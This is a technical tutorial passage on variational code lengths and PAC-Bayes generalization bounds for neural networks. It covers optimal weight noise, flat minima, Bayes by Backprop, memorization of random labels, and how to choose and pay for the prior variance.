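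Code length also bounds the error rate directly. Setting $\beta=\ln2$ in Catoni's bound, and using the fact that every misclassified label costs at least one bit, gives

$$e(q)\le2\left(1-2^{-\ell}\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{L_{\text{var}}(q)+\log_2\frac1\delta}{n},$$

where $L_{\text{var}}$ is now in bits. The bound is non-vacuous whenever $\ell$ is below one bit per label, and at 0.1 bits it guarantees a test error of at most 13.4%. For comparison, the uniform code for ten classes uses 3.32 bits per label.

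The value of $\beta$ that produces a code length does not generally produce the tightest guarantee. A simpler bound in Alquier's tutorial shows the problem. At the same setting, it limits the expected log loss to

$$\frac{L_{\text{var}}(q)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}+\frac{B^2}{8}.$$

The last term stays the same however much data Alice collects. (Germain and colleagues give a constant four times as large.) If she stops the network from assigning any label a probability below 0.001, $B$ is 6.9 nats and the last term alone is 6.0 nats, while guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 nats. Catoni's exponential form gives a tighter bound. If $n$ is large enough to ignore $\ln\frac1\delta$, a code of 0.1 nats per label gives a bound of about 0.66 nats, which is still more than six times the code length.

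*Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) likewise notes that the simple bound does not converge at the setting where it matches Bayesian inference. Germain and colleagues make the bound converge by multiplying the average training loss by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ before adding the KL divergence, but that sum is no longer the length of a code for the labels.

McAllester's bound puts the KL divergence under a square root. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) describes this as the only difference between the bound and the marginal likelihood when the loss is log loss. The square root changes the trade-off between fit and precision. In the invented example, one more nat of KL divergence adds about $1.6/n$ to the bound but $1/n$ to the code length per example.

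### What the guarantee requires

A variational code length needs no assumption about where the labels came from. If all of Alice's cat photographs happen to include a sofa, a network that detects sofas will shorten her message, and Bob will still decode it correctly. But the code length alone gives her no information about cats photographed outdoors. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the error on unseen examples, but only those from the same distribution as the training set.

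The bound also holds only with probability $1-\delta$, since the training set may happen to be unrepresentative. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million adds 10.8 nats to the 512 in the example, which raises the bound only from 0.151 to 0.152.

The requirement that the loss be bounded is harder to meet. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake on a rare kind of image could dominate the expected loss even if no such image appears in the training set. In a code, a label with predicted probability one in a million just takes 20 bits to encode. Germain and colleagues first avoid the problem by giving zero prior probability to any network whose log loss leaves the allowed range, which a Gaussian prior does not do. Alice could instead set a minimum for the predicted probabilities. Bounds for unbounded losses also exist, but they typically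 assume that very large losses are rare enough to keep an exponential average finite, as Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*.

Neither theory allows a prior that depends on the labels. Bob has the inputs, so a code may use a prior computed from them, whereas the standard PAC-Bayes theorem requires a prior independent of the whole sample. If the prior could depend on the labels, Alice could train a network on random labels, use the same narrow Gaussian centred on the trained weights as both prior and posterior, and report a KL divergence of zero. With two classes and no training errors, the bound on test error would then be close to zero, even though the network would predict new labels no better than chance. Dziugaite and Roy adjust the prior variance after seeing the data, but they account for this with a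 union bound, which loosens the guarantee.

### From the stochastic network to the mean weights

All these bounds apply to a stochastic network, which draws new weights from $q$ for each prediction. Most users of a trained network want a single set of weights, usually the mean $w$. The theorem doesn't cover that network without further assumptions. Any single setting of the weights has probability zero under a Gaussian, so the network at $w$ could misclassify everything without changing $e(q)$.

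Some alternatives to the mean need little extra work. Alquier proves a bound for a single draw from $q$, in which $\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$ for that draw replaces the KL divergence. This log ratio is also the net code length for $\theta$ in the bits-back scheme. The guarantee can then fail because of an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky training set. Alice could also take a majority vote over many draws. With two classes, the vote has at most twice the error of the stochastic network, so 0.15 becomes 0.30.

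Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, treat the mean weights directly. They define the Jensen gap as the loss at the mean weights minus the average loss under weights drawn from $q$. Writing $G_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{test}}$ for its average over the training examples and its expectation on new ones, they show that

$$\text{test loss at }w\;\le\;\text{training loss at }w+\text{PAC-Bayes penalty}+\left(G_{\text{test}}-G_{\text{train}}\right).$$

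Suppose the training loss is 0.05 with noisy weights and 0.01 with the mean weights, and the PAC-Bayes bound for the stochastic network is 0.15. If removing the noise also lowered the loss on new examples by 0.04, the bound for the mean network would be 0.11. Alice can estimate $G_{\text{train}}$ but not $G_{\text{test}}$, so the bound for the mean network depends on how far apart the two can be.

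Lemire Paquin and colleagues limit this difference by assuming that both the loss and the network's outputs change smoothly with the weights. The difference then adds terms to the bound that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ and depend on the outputs' first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. These terms grow with the width of the noise, while the KL divergence usually falls as the noise widens towards the prior, so the choice of width has to balance the two. An older approach by Neyshabur and colleagues counts a training example as correct only if the output for the right class exceeds the others by a set margin, large enough to tolerate the noise. Gradient descent can't optimize that count, but the smooth loss in the 2026 bounds can also be used as the training loss.

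The smoothness requirement excludes the error rate, which jumps when a prediction changes class. Alice would have to bound a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. The 2026 theorems also use the posterior $N(w,\sigma^2I)$, which gives every weight the same variance, so they do not cover a diagonal Gaussian posterior with a separate variance for each weight.

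## How much noise each weight should carry: posterior spread against fit to the labels

A narrow posterior has a large KL divergence from the prior, while a wide one adds noise that worsens the network's predictions. The best width for a weight therefore depends on how quickly the predictions get worse as that weight changes. Near a minimum of the training loss, a short calculation gives this width.

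### The best variance for one weight

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average training loss, in nats per label. The slope there is zero, so shifting one weight by a small amount $u$ raises the average loss by about $\tfrac12hu^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, the second derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight. If $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $s$, then $u^2$ is $s$ on average, and the $n$ labels together take about $\tfrac12nhs$ more nats. Adding the KL divergence for the same weight gives

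$$C(s)=\tfrac12nhs+\tfrac12\left[\frac s\lambda-1+\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda}+\ln\frac\lambda s\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives the optimal posterior variance:

$$\frac1s=nh+\frac1\lambda.$$

The posterior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is the sum of $nh$, which comes from the labels, and $1/\lambda$, which comes from the prior. Pitas derives the same result for full covariance matrices and identifies it as a Laplace approximation, the standard method of fitting a Gaussian to the peak of an exact posterior.

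At the optimum, the terms that contain $s$ outside the logarithm add up to $\tfrac12$ and cancel the $-\tfrac12$. If the mean of the weight stays at the prior mean, the total cost is therefore

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac\lambda s=\tfrac12\ln(1+nh\lambda)\ \text{nats}.$$

This includes both the KL divergence and how much the fit to the labels worsens. For MNIST, with $n=60{,}000$ and the earlier prior variance of $\lambda=0.0025$, the values in nats are as follows.

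| Curvature $h$ | Posterior standard deviation | Extra cost of labels | KL divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 2.51 |

At the optimum, noise in one weight never adds more than half a nat to the code length of the labels, however high the curvature. The KL divergence grows without limit as the curvature increases, but only logarithmically. The weight in the running example, whose posterior is half as wide as its prior, would have a curvature of 0.02.

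Even a fraction of a bit per weight adds up in a large network. A million weights with a curvature of 0.01 would take 661 kbits, more than three times the uniform code for MNIST. At a curvature of 0.0021 they would still take as many bits as the uniform code, before counting any that Alice needs for moving the means. A large network can therefore compress its labels only if the loss is almost completely flat in most of its weights.

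When $nh\lambda$ is much larger than 1, the code length for a weight is close to $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats plus a constant, and the posterior standard deviation is close to $1/\sqrt{nh}$. This code length matches the classical rule of about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. Doubling the training set adds half a bit for each such weight and nothing for a weight with zero curvature.

Getting the variance wrong is expensive. If $s$ is $r$ times its optimal value, the cost rises by

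$$\tfrac12(r-1-\ln r)\ \text{nats}.$$

A variance ten times too large adds 3.3 nats per weight to the code length, and one ten times too small adds 0.7, so it is safer to err on the narrow side. A variance twice as large as it should be adds only 0.15 nats, but across a million weights this comes to 221 kbits, again more than the uniform code. The formula also holds for weights with zero curvature, so training must set the variances accurately even for weights that have no effect on the predictions.

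Training also chooses the means. Consider one weight on its own, and let $\hat w$ be the value at which the training loss is lowest. The KL divergence pulls the mean back towards $w_0$, and the best compromise lies a fraction

$$\frac{nh\lambda}{1+nh\lambda}$$

of the way from $w_0$ to $\hat w$. That is 60% of the way for a curvature of 0.01 and 99% for a curvature of 1. A weight with zero curvature returns to $w_0$ and takes on the full prior variance, so it costs nothing.

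These results treat the loss as quadratic. If the noise is independent across weights, the cross terms average to zero and only each weight's own curvature affects the expected loss, so the weights themselves don't have to act independently. But the loss has to stay quadratic over a large distance, because noise that moves each of a million weights by about 0.05 moves the network a distance of about 50. Pitas plotted the loss along four random directions from trained networks, for two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to quadratic out to the distance where the noisy weights typically land. A random direction mixes all the weights, so these plots support the approximation on average but give little evidence about the few sharpest directions.

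### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked flat minima to short descriptions in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They looked for the largest box in weight space within which the training error stays below a set tolerance. The number of bits needed to state the weights falls as the logarithm of the box's volume grows. In the Gaussian calculation, summing $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/s)$ over the weights similarly gives the logarithm of the prior's volume divided by the posterior's.

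Hinton and van Camp's method requires choosing a good prior in advance, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber saw as its weakness. Their own method doesn't require one. Without a prior, though, the volume of a box can rank solutions but can't give a code length that Alice could compare with the uniform code. On a noisy two-class problem, their method effectively pruned all but one hidden unit, while ordinary training kept adjusting weights to fit the outliers.

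In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) prove an upper bound on the information in the weights that rises with the total curvature at the minimum. They use a different prior and kind of noise, and they note that a network with little information in its weights may still be at a sharp minimum.

Curvature alone is also an unreliable measure because it depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no prediction, but it divides the curvature for the incoming weights by 100 and multiplies the curvature for the outgoing weights by 100. The code length depends on the product $h\lambda$ and on the distance from $w_0$, so a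 weight whose curvature fell because the weight grew large still adds to the code length.

The formula gives the best width at a given minimum, but the width also influences which minimum training reaches. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant learning rate tends to settle where the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, is about 2 divided by the learning rate, because its steps overshoot where the sharpness is higher. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise in the weights lowers this threshold. Wider noise lowers it further, as does averaging each step over fewer noise samples. On CIFAR-10, training with the same fixed noise variance for every weight led to flatter solutions and higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent for three kinds of network.

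They also warn that training on the variational objective does not by itself guarantee a flat minimum or even a low value of the objective. In their experiments with learned variances, larger learning rates and smaller batches reached lower values. A poor code length can therefore come from the training settings.

### How training finds the means and variances

In practice, gradient descent usually adjusts $w$ and $s$ together, without first measuring the curvature. The expected log loss is difficult to compute because it is an average over all the networks the posterior could produce. Hinton and van Camp computed the corresponding squared error exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. They used a lookup table to find how noise in a hidden unit's input changes the mean and variance of its output. Graves replaced the exact calculation with random sampling, which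 works for almost any network that ordinary gradient descent can train.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, developed a version called Bayes by Backprop. For every weight it stores the mean $w$ and an unrestricted number $a$, from which it computes the standard deviation as

$$\sqrt s=\ln(1+e^a).$$

This is positive whatever value $a$ takes, so a gradient step can never produce a negative standard deviation. (Hinton and van Camp, and later Dziugaite and Roy, trained the logarithm of the variance for the same reason.) A standard deviation of 0.025 corresponds to $a\approx-3.68$. With a Gaussian prior, one training step looks like this:

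1. Draw a number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to $\theta=w+\sqrt s\,\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the gradient $g$ of the log loss with respect to $\theta$, by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Use $g$ as the gradient for the mean and $g\varepsilon$ as the gradient for the standard deviation.
5. Add the gradients of the KL divergence, which follow from its formula.
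6. Convert the gradient for $\sqrt s$ into one for $a$ with the chain rule, and update $w$ and $a$.

Writing $\theta$ in terms of $\varepsilon$ is called reparameterization. Since the distribution of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $w$ or $s$, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of it. Blundell and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from the same draw instead of using its formula, which let them use non-Gaussian priors. Neither method performed better where they could compare the two.

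The algorithm gets curvature information from the product $g\varepsilon$ without computing a second derivative. Near a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is about $nh\sqrt s\,\varepsilon$, because the slope is proportional to how far the noise moves the weight. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ and averaging gives $nh\sqrt s$, which is the derivative of $\tfrac12nhs$ with respect to $\sqrt s$.

Graves worked with the variance directly. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $s$ is half the second derivative of the loss, averaged over the posterior. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero therefore gives

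$$\frac1s=n\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}[h(\theta)]+\frac1\lambda,$$

which is the earlier formula with an average curvature in place of the curvature at one point. This version doesn't assume a quadratic loss. Graves approximated the second derivatives by squared gradients, which is accurate when the network's predicted probabilities match the data. Blundell and colleagues present their unbiased gradients as an improvement on this approximation.

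Training usually processes the data in small batches, and the KL divergence has to be divided among them. Alice sends the weights only once, so with $B$ batches Graves adds $1/B$ of the KL divergence to each batch's loss. Adding all of it to every batch's loss would multiply its influence by $B$. Blundell and colleagues got good results from an uneven split in which the first batch of each pass through the data takes about half of the KL divergence, the second a quarter, and so on.

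The method doubles the number of trainable parameters, as the introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. It also makes the gradients noisier, particularly with one weight sample per step, as in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that variational learning can work for large networks, contrary to what many researchers had thought for years. Its optimizer, IVON, matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimizer, when training GPT-2 and large image classifiers from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation. IVON sets the posterior precision from a running average of curvature estimates, so it settles at the same balance between labels and prior as the formula above.

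### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on a task with very little data, where controlling the information in the weights should help most. The network predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. They trained on 105 molecules and tested on 420. With four hidden units, the network had 521 weights, about five per training molecule. Instead of the single fixed Gaussian prior used elsewhere here, they used a mixture of five Gaussians and fitted it during training.

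Hinton and van Camp measured error relative to that of guessing the mean effectiveness every time, so a useless network scores about 1. Without noise or any penalty on the weights, the network scored 0.967. They ran their method five times from different random starting points, and the run with the lowest total loss scored 0.286. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights, scored 0.317 at best, and that required a careful search for the penalty strength.

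The improvement over weight decay is small and comes from a single data set. Linear regression with a penalty reached 0.291 when Hinton and van Camp chose the penalty using the test data. They called this cheating, but the result suggests that the task hardly needed a neural network. They described their results as preliminary.

A more serious problem appeared when training minimized the full description length from the start. All the weights except the output bias quickly became equal and negative, and the bias then set the output to the mean of the training targets, whatever the input. The solution was to multiply the KL divergence by a coefficient, the KL weight, and raise it from 0.05 to 1 in eleven steps. Training ran for 100 updates at each value below 1, then continued at 1 until the cost stopped changing.

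With a KL weight of $\kappa$, the optimal variance satisfies

$$\frac1s=\frac{nh}\kappa+\frac1\lambda.$$

A KL weight of 0.05 therefore has the same effect as 20 copies of every training case, or 2,100 cases instead of 105. The formula also suggests why training collapsed without this weighting. Early on, the hidden units compute nothing useful and have little influence on the output, so the curvature for their incoming weights is close to zero. The loss is then lowest when the posterior for each of these weights equals the prior, and once the posterior is that wide, its noise hides any signal the weight could have learned to carry.

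This gradual increase, now called KL warm-up, led training to a network that predicted far better than the useless one. But Hinton and van Camp report that the useless network had the lowest total description length of all the solutions they found, so warm-up had not just helped training avoid a bad local optimum. They called this result "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights.

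The small number of training cases makes this less surprising. In Hinton and van Camp's code, reducing the mean squared error on the training set to a tenth of its original value shortens the description by $\tfrac{105}{2}\ln10\approx121$ nats. Divided among 521 weights, that is 0.23 nats each, less than it takes to describe a weight with a curvature of 0.01 in the MNIST example. The fitted prior probably added to the problem. Hinton and van Camp didn't count the nats needed to describe it, so it could concentrate around the common value of 520 identical weights, which would then take almost no nats to describe. The experiment is some evidence that noisy weights help training, but it doesn't support choosing a network by its description length, because doing so would have meant choosing the useless one.

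### Why random labels cannot be compressed

Random labels make a cleaner test because they have no relationship to the inputs for a network to learn. Ordinary training can still fit them almost perfectly, but a code length that includes the weights should distinguish this memorization from learning.

The earlier count of short codewords gives the limit of $n\log_2K-\delta-1$ bits directly. Let $m=n\log_2K-\delta$. Fewer than $2^m$ of the $K^n$ equally likely sequences can have a codeword shorter than $m-1$ bits, so the probability of drawing one of them is less than

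$$\frac{2^m}{K^n}=2^{-\delta}.$$

(The proof that Blier and Ollivier print ends with a slip: it gives a number of sequences where a number of bits should stand.)

Counting messages doesn't directly bound the variational code length, which is a message's length minus the bits recovered from it. But we can bound it using the Bayesian code, whose probabilities $p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$ sum to 1 over all $K^n$ label sequences. For uniformly random labels, $K^n\,p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$ therefore has mean 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches $2^\delta$, a saving of at least $\delta$ bits over uniform coding, with probability at most $2^{-\delta}$. Since the variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian one, the probability that some posterior saves $\delta$ bits or more is also at most $2^{-\delta}$, whatever algorithm produced it.

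Memorizing random labels can therefore only move bits from the labels to the weights, so the total code length is at best equal to that of the uniform code. A network that has memorized all 60,000 labels of a randomly relabelled MNIST must have a KL divergence of at least about 138,000 nats (199 kbits), apart from a chance saving of a few bits.

Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units each on random labels. Ordinary gradient descent could overfit these labels. With variational learning, the code length converged to that of the uniform code and the KL divergence fell to zero, so the weights contained no information about the labels. The same network compressed the real labels to well below the length of the uniform code, and about half of the total code length was information in the weights.

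### Between memorizing and ignoring

Achille and Soatto varied the KL weight to predict when a network will memorize random labels. Memorizing one more random label out of ten classes reduces the log loss by $\ln10\approx2.30$ nats and adds at least 2.30 nats of information to the weights. This lowers the training objective if the KL weight is below 1 and the network stores the label efficiently, but never if the KL weight is above 1. The network should therefore switch from memorizing everything to memorizing nothing as the KL weight rises past about 1, regardless of its architecture or the number of examples.

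They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A small convolutional network switched sharply near 1 for training sets of various sizes. With 10,000 examples, three different architectures all switched at somewhat lower values, and the most modern, a ResNet, came closest to 1. One would expect an inefficient code to lower the switching value, since the KL divergence is an upper bound on the information in the weights and a network may need more than 2.30 nats of KL divergence per label.

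Achille and Soatto measured this inefficiency too. They held the KL weight at 0.1, low enough for the network to memorize labels, and gradually replaced the real labels of 30,000 images with random ones. With every label random, the weights held about 3 nats more information per example than with the real labels. At that rate, the break-even KL weight would be about 0.77. The experiments used multiplicative noise and a prior uniform over the logarithm of each weight's size, so the figures aren't code lengths for Gaussian weights. Because that prior doesn't have a finite total, only differences in information are meaningful.

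Unlike random labels, thousands of real labels can be predicted from one regularity, which Alice has to send only once. Achille and Soatto found a wide range of KL weights above 1 at which the network still fitted real labels without memorizing them. As the training set grew, the information needed to fit real labels levelled off, while the information needed for random labels kept growing in proportion to the set's size. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) derives a related boundary for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The boundary is where a mutual information equals the logarithm of the number of training examples.

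The extra information needed for memorization probably takes the form of narrower posteriors. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had wrong labels. After an image classifier was trained to convergence, the paper compared examples by how their losses respond to changes in the weights, and the mislabelled images formed a distinct cluster. The paper's explanation is that memorizing an exception requires very precise weights, whereas examples that share features leave a much larger region of low loss. In the formula for $s$, exceptions raise the curvature, which makes the best posterior narrower and its KL divergence larger.

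### A network that kept its memorized labels

Dziugaite and Roy also tried random labels and got a very different result from Blier and Ollivier. They used 55,000 MNIST images with two classes and a network with 472,000 weights and one hidden layer of 600 units. After 120 passes through the data with ordinary training, the training error was 0.007 and the test error was 0.508, no better than guessing. They then set the posterior mean to these weights and minimized their PAC-Bayes objective for 500,000 steps.

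The training error of the stochastic network rose only to 0.112, and the KL divergence ended at 201,131 nats, compared with 5,144 for the same architecture on real labels. Dziugaite and Roy list the resulting bound as 1.352, which is only the square-root term of the objective. They gave this term because the actual bound is vacuous whenever it exceeds 1. They remark that the training error would ideally have risen to nearly 50% and the KL divergence would have fallen to nearly zero.

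Their objective favoured a network that ignores the labels. Such a network has a log loss of one bit per label and almost no KL divergence, so its objective value would have been about 1.02. The network they ended with had a log loss of at least 0.11 bits per label, since log loss in bits is never below the error rate. Its objective value was therefore at least 1.46, so minimization had stopped far from the best solution available. The network was even worse as a code, because its KL divergence alone comes to 290 kbits, more than five times the 55 kbits that the uniform code needs for these labels.

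One likely reason is the starting point. Blier and Ollivier used variational learning in place of ordinary training, so their network had not already memorized the labels. Dziugaite and Roy's network began in a narrow region that fitted nearly every label, and they made the initial variances and the learning rate ten times smaller than in their runs on real labels. The weights shifted considerably during the 500,000 steps, but not far enough to lose the fit to the memorized labels.

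The square root in Dziugaite and Roy's objective also weakens the pressure to reduce the KL divergence, because it flattens out as the divergence grows. At 201,131 nats, with the log loss converted from bits to nats, removing one nat of KL divergence lowered the objective only as much as improving the label fit by about 0.13 nats. This is equivalent to a KL weight of 0.13, well inside the range where Achille and Soatto's networks memorized. Blier and Ollivier's objective keeps the KL weight at 1, which Dziugaite and Roy's reaches only when the KL divergence has dropped to about 3,300 nats.

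The two experiments also differ in architecture and number of classes, so they can't show how much each cause contributed. Minimizing Dziugaite and Roy's objective from the random initial weights $w_0$ instead of the memorized ones would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the square root.

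## How the prior variance is chosen and paid for

The examples so far took a prior variance of $\lambda=0.0025$ as given. Alice has to choose this number, and it affects the code length of every weight. A narrow prior makes the code much longer when a weight's mean moves away from $w_0$, while a wide prior makes it longer when the weight's distribution is narrowed, even if its mean barely moved.

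### The best shared variance

Adding up the cost of all $d$ weights gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2+\sum_i s_i}{\lambda}-d+d\ln\lambda-\sum_i\ln s_i\right]\ \text{nats}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best shared value,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2+\sum_i s_i}{d}.$$

This is the average squared distance, per weight, between a network drawn from the posterior and the prior mean. At this value the first term equals $d$ and cancels the $-d$, which leaves

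$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda^*}{s_i}.$$

Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 0.001. Training has moved the mean of one by 0.1 and left the other at its prior mean, so the optimal prior variance is $\lambda^*=(0.01+0.002)/2=0.006$. The description lengths in nats are as follows.

| Prior variance | Moving the mean | Narrowing both weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
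| 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.93 | 3.03 |

If the prior variance $\lambda$ is $r$ times its best value, the KL divergence rises by $\tfrac12(1/r-1+\ln r)$ nats per weight. A variance ten times too small adds 3.3 nats per weight and one ten times too large adds 0.7, so it is safer to make the prior too wide than too narrow, unlike the posterior.

In a large network, most weights may have no effect on the labels, and the best posterior for them is the prior itself. Substituting this into the formula for $\lambda^*$ removes these weights, so the best prior variance is an average over only the $k$ weights that the labels constrain. The unconstrained weights can still slow training. If Alice alternates between resetting $\lambda$ and adjusting the posterior variances, each round moves $\lambda$ only a fraction $k/d$ of the remaining distance to its best value.

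### Why a fitted prior has to be paid for

The formula for $\lambda^*$ contains $w$ and $s$, which Alice learned from the labels. Bob can't compute $\lambda^*$ himself, because he needs the prior to decode the weights and the weights to decode the labels. If Alice counts only the KL divergence at $\lambda^*$, she is using the shortest of many codes for each label sequence without telling Bob which one. Those lengths can violate the Kraft inequality, as they did in the example with nine coins.

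For a similar reason, the PAC-Bayes theorem does not apply if Alice picks $\lambda$ after seeing the training set. The theorem guarantees that the bound for one prior, fixed in advance, fails with probability at most $\delta$. To choose $\lambda$ afterwards, Alice needs the bounds for all the values she might pick to hold together. A training set for which one bound holds may violate another, so the probability that at least one fails can be larger than $\delta$.

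Hinton and van Camp fitted the prior's mean and variance during training and called the result "a funny kind of prior". They noted that it makes sense if the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a hyper-prior, a probability distribution over the prior's mean and variance, which would account for the bits needed to send those two numbers. In practice, Hinton and van Camp ignored these bits.

Graves ignored the bits needed to describe the prior's parameters too, but advised against giving the prior many of them. In the Gaussian version, all weights share one prior mean, the average of the posterior means, and one prior variance, given by the formula for $\lambda^*$. Graves recomputed both after every training step. These two numbers add very little to the description of the 139,536 weights in Graves's speech-recognition network.

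Fitting the prior can still harm training. With exact weights instead of noisy ones, Graves's network got 35.1% of phonemes (speech sounds) wrong when the Gaussian prior was fitted, compared with 27.4% when the prior had mean zero and a fixed variance of 0.1. Graves thought the likely cause was that the fitted variance had shrunk to about 0.003. For exact weights, the part of the description length that depends on the weights is $\tfrac d2\ln(\|w-w_0\|^2/d)$ once the prior variance is optimal. This falls without limit as the weights approach the prior mean, so training can reduce the description length by moving the weights toward the prior mean while the prior variance shrinks. With a Gaussian posterior, $\lambda^*$ can't fall below the average of the $s_i$, and the KL divergence can't fall below zero. Graves's network with noisy weights and a fully fitted prior had an error rate of 23.8%,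 the lowest of the ten combinations of prior and posterior compared.

Blier and Ollivier kept the prior fixed during training but chose its standard deviation, 0.05, to give the shortest code. Their formula for the code length leaves out the bits needed to specify this choice. Strictly speaking, it should include them, but specifying one of a thousand candidate standard deviations takes only ten bits, compared with 199,000 for the uniform code for MNIST.

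### Paying with a grid

A test-error bound can include the same kind of penalty. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana applied a PAC-Bayes bound to neural networks with two hidden units. According to Dziugaite and Roy, Langford and Caruana searched for the largest change to each weight that raised the training error by no more than a set amount, such as 1%, and made the weight's posterior variance proportional to that change. They chose the prior variance from a discrete set and used a union bound to account for the choice. In a large network, changing a single weight often has no measurable effect on the error, so Dziugaite and Roy learned the posterior variances by gradient descent but kept the union bound for the prior variance.

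Their grid of prior variances is

$$\lambda=c\,e^{-j/b},\qquad j=1,2,3,\dots$$

where $c$ is an upper limit and $b$ sets how fine the grid is. The bound at point $j$ may fail with probability

$$\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2j^2}.$$

(The text of their paper omits the $\delta$, but their final formula includes it.) Since the sum of $1/j^2$ over all $j$ is $\pi^2/6$, these failure probabilities add up to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound therefore holds at every grid point at once, and Alice can use whichever gives the best result. In the theorem, $\ln\frac n\delta$ becomes

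$$\ln\frac n\delta+2\ln j+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy set $b=100$ and $c=0.1$ and started training at $\lambda=e^{-6}$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0498. The nearest grid point is number 370, where the two extra terms total 12.3 nats. With 55,000 training examples, these terms add about 0.0002 to the right-hand side of the theorem.

During training they treated $\lambda$ as continuous, replacing $j$ with $b\ln(c/\lambda)$, and adjusted it by gradient descent along with the means and variances. Afterwards they rounded $\lambda$ to whichever neighbouring grid point gave the better bound. A fine grid is worth the extra nats needed to index it, because even a small rounding error in $\lambda$ affects the KL term for every weight. With the posterior held fixed, rounding on their grid adds at most about 3 nats of KL divergence for a network of 471,000 weights, the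 size of one they trained. Setting $b=1$ would reduce the index term by 9.2 nats but could add up to 29,000 nats of KL divergence.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* notes that a mixture of priors can replace the union bound.

 In that 2022 survey, the argument covers any list of priors with fixed shares that add up to 1. Let $p_j$ be the Gaussian prior at grid point $j$, give it the share $a_j=6/(\pi^2j^2)$, and let $p=\sum_ja_jp_j$. Since $p$ is nowhere smaller than $a_jp_j$,

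$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_j)+\ln\frac1{a_j}.$$

The last term is the same 12.3 nats, which in the code is equivalent to sending Bob the index $j$ in 17.8 bits. Alice and Bob can agree on the whole mixture before Alice sees any labels, so this inequality makes both the code length and the test-error bound valid.

### A separate variance for every weight

If one fitted variance is so cheap, Alice might want one for every weight. The best choice for weight $i$ is $\lambda_i=s_i+(w_i-w_{0,i})^2$, and its KL divergence falls to

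$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{s_i}\right).$$

In the two-weight example, this reduces the total from 1.79 to 1.20 nats. The weight that stayed at its prior mean now adds nothing to the total, even if Alice specifies it to twenty decimal places, because the prior contains the information about its precision.

If each weight had its own prior variance, Bob would need $d$ variances instead of one. Even on a coarse grid with $b=1$, a variance near $e^{-6}$ takes more than 3 nats to send, so a million of them would take over 4 Mbits, about 26 times the length of the uniform code for CIFAR-10. If these bits are left out, the result is neither a valid code length nor a valid bound, but it can still help show where the looseness comes from. Pitas optimized the prior covariance for this kind of analysis.

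A better choice is to use a few prior variances, each shared by a large group of weights. Hinton and van Camp recommended separate priors for the weights into and out of the hidden layer, because inputs and outputs can have very different scales. Suppose the best prior variance is 0.001 for half the weights and 0.01 for the other half. Using a separate variance for each half instead of a shared 0.0055 saves 0.28 nats per weight. With a million weights, this saves 277,000 nats, while the second variance adds only about a dozen.

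### Where to centre the prior

The prior mean $w_0$ also has $d$ entries, but Alice can choose them for free as long as she doesn't use the labels. Zero is the obvious choice, and Graves found that a fitted Gaussian prior tended to have a mean near zero. Dziugaite and Roy instead used the random weights from which training started. Bob can generate these from a shared seed. (If Alice tried a hundred seeds and kept the best, she would owe another $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats.)

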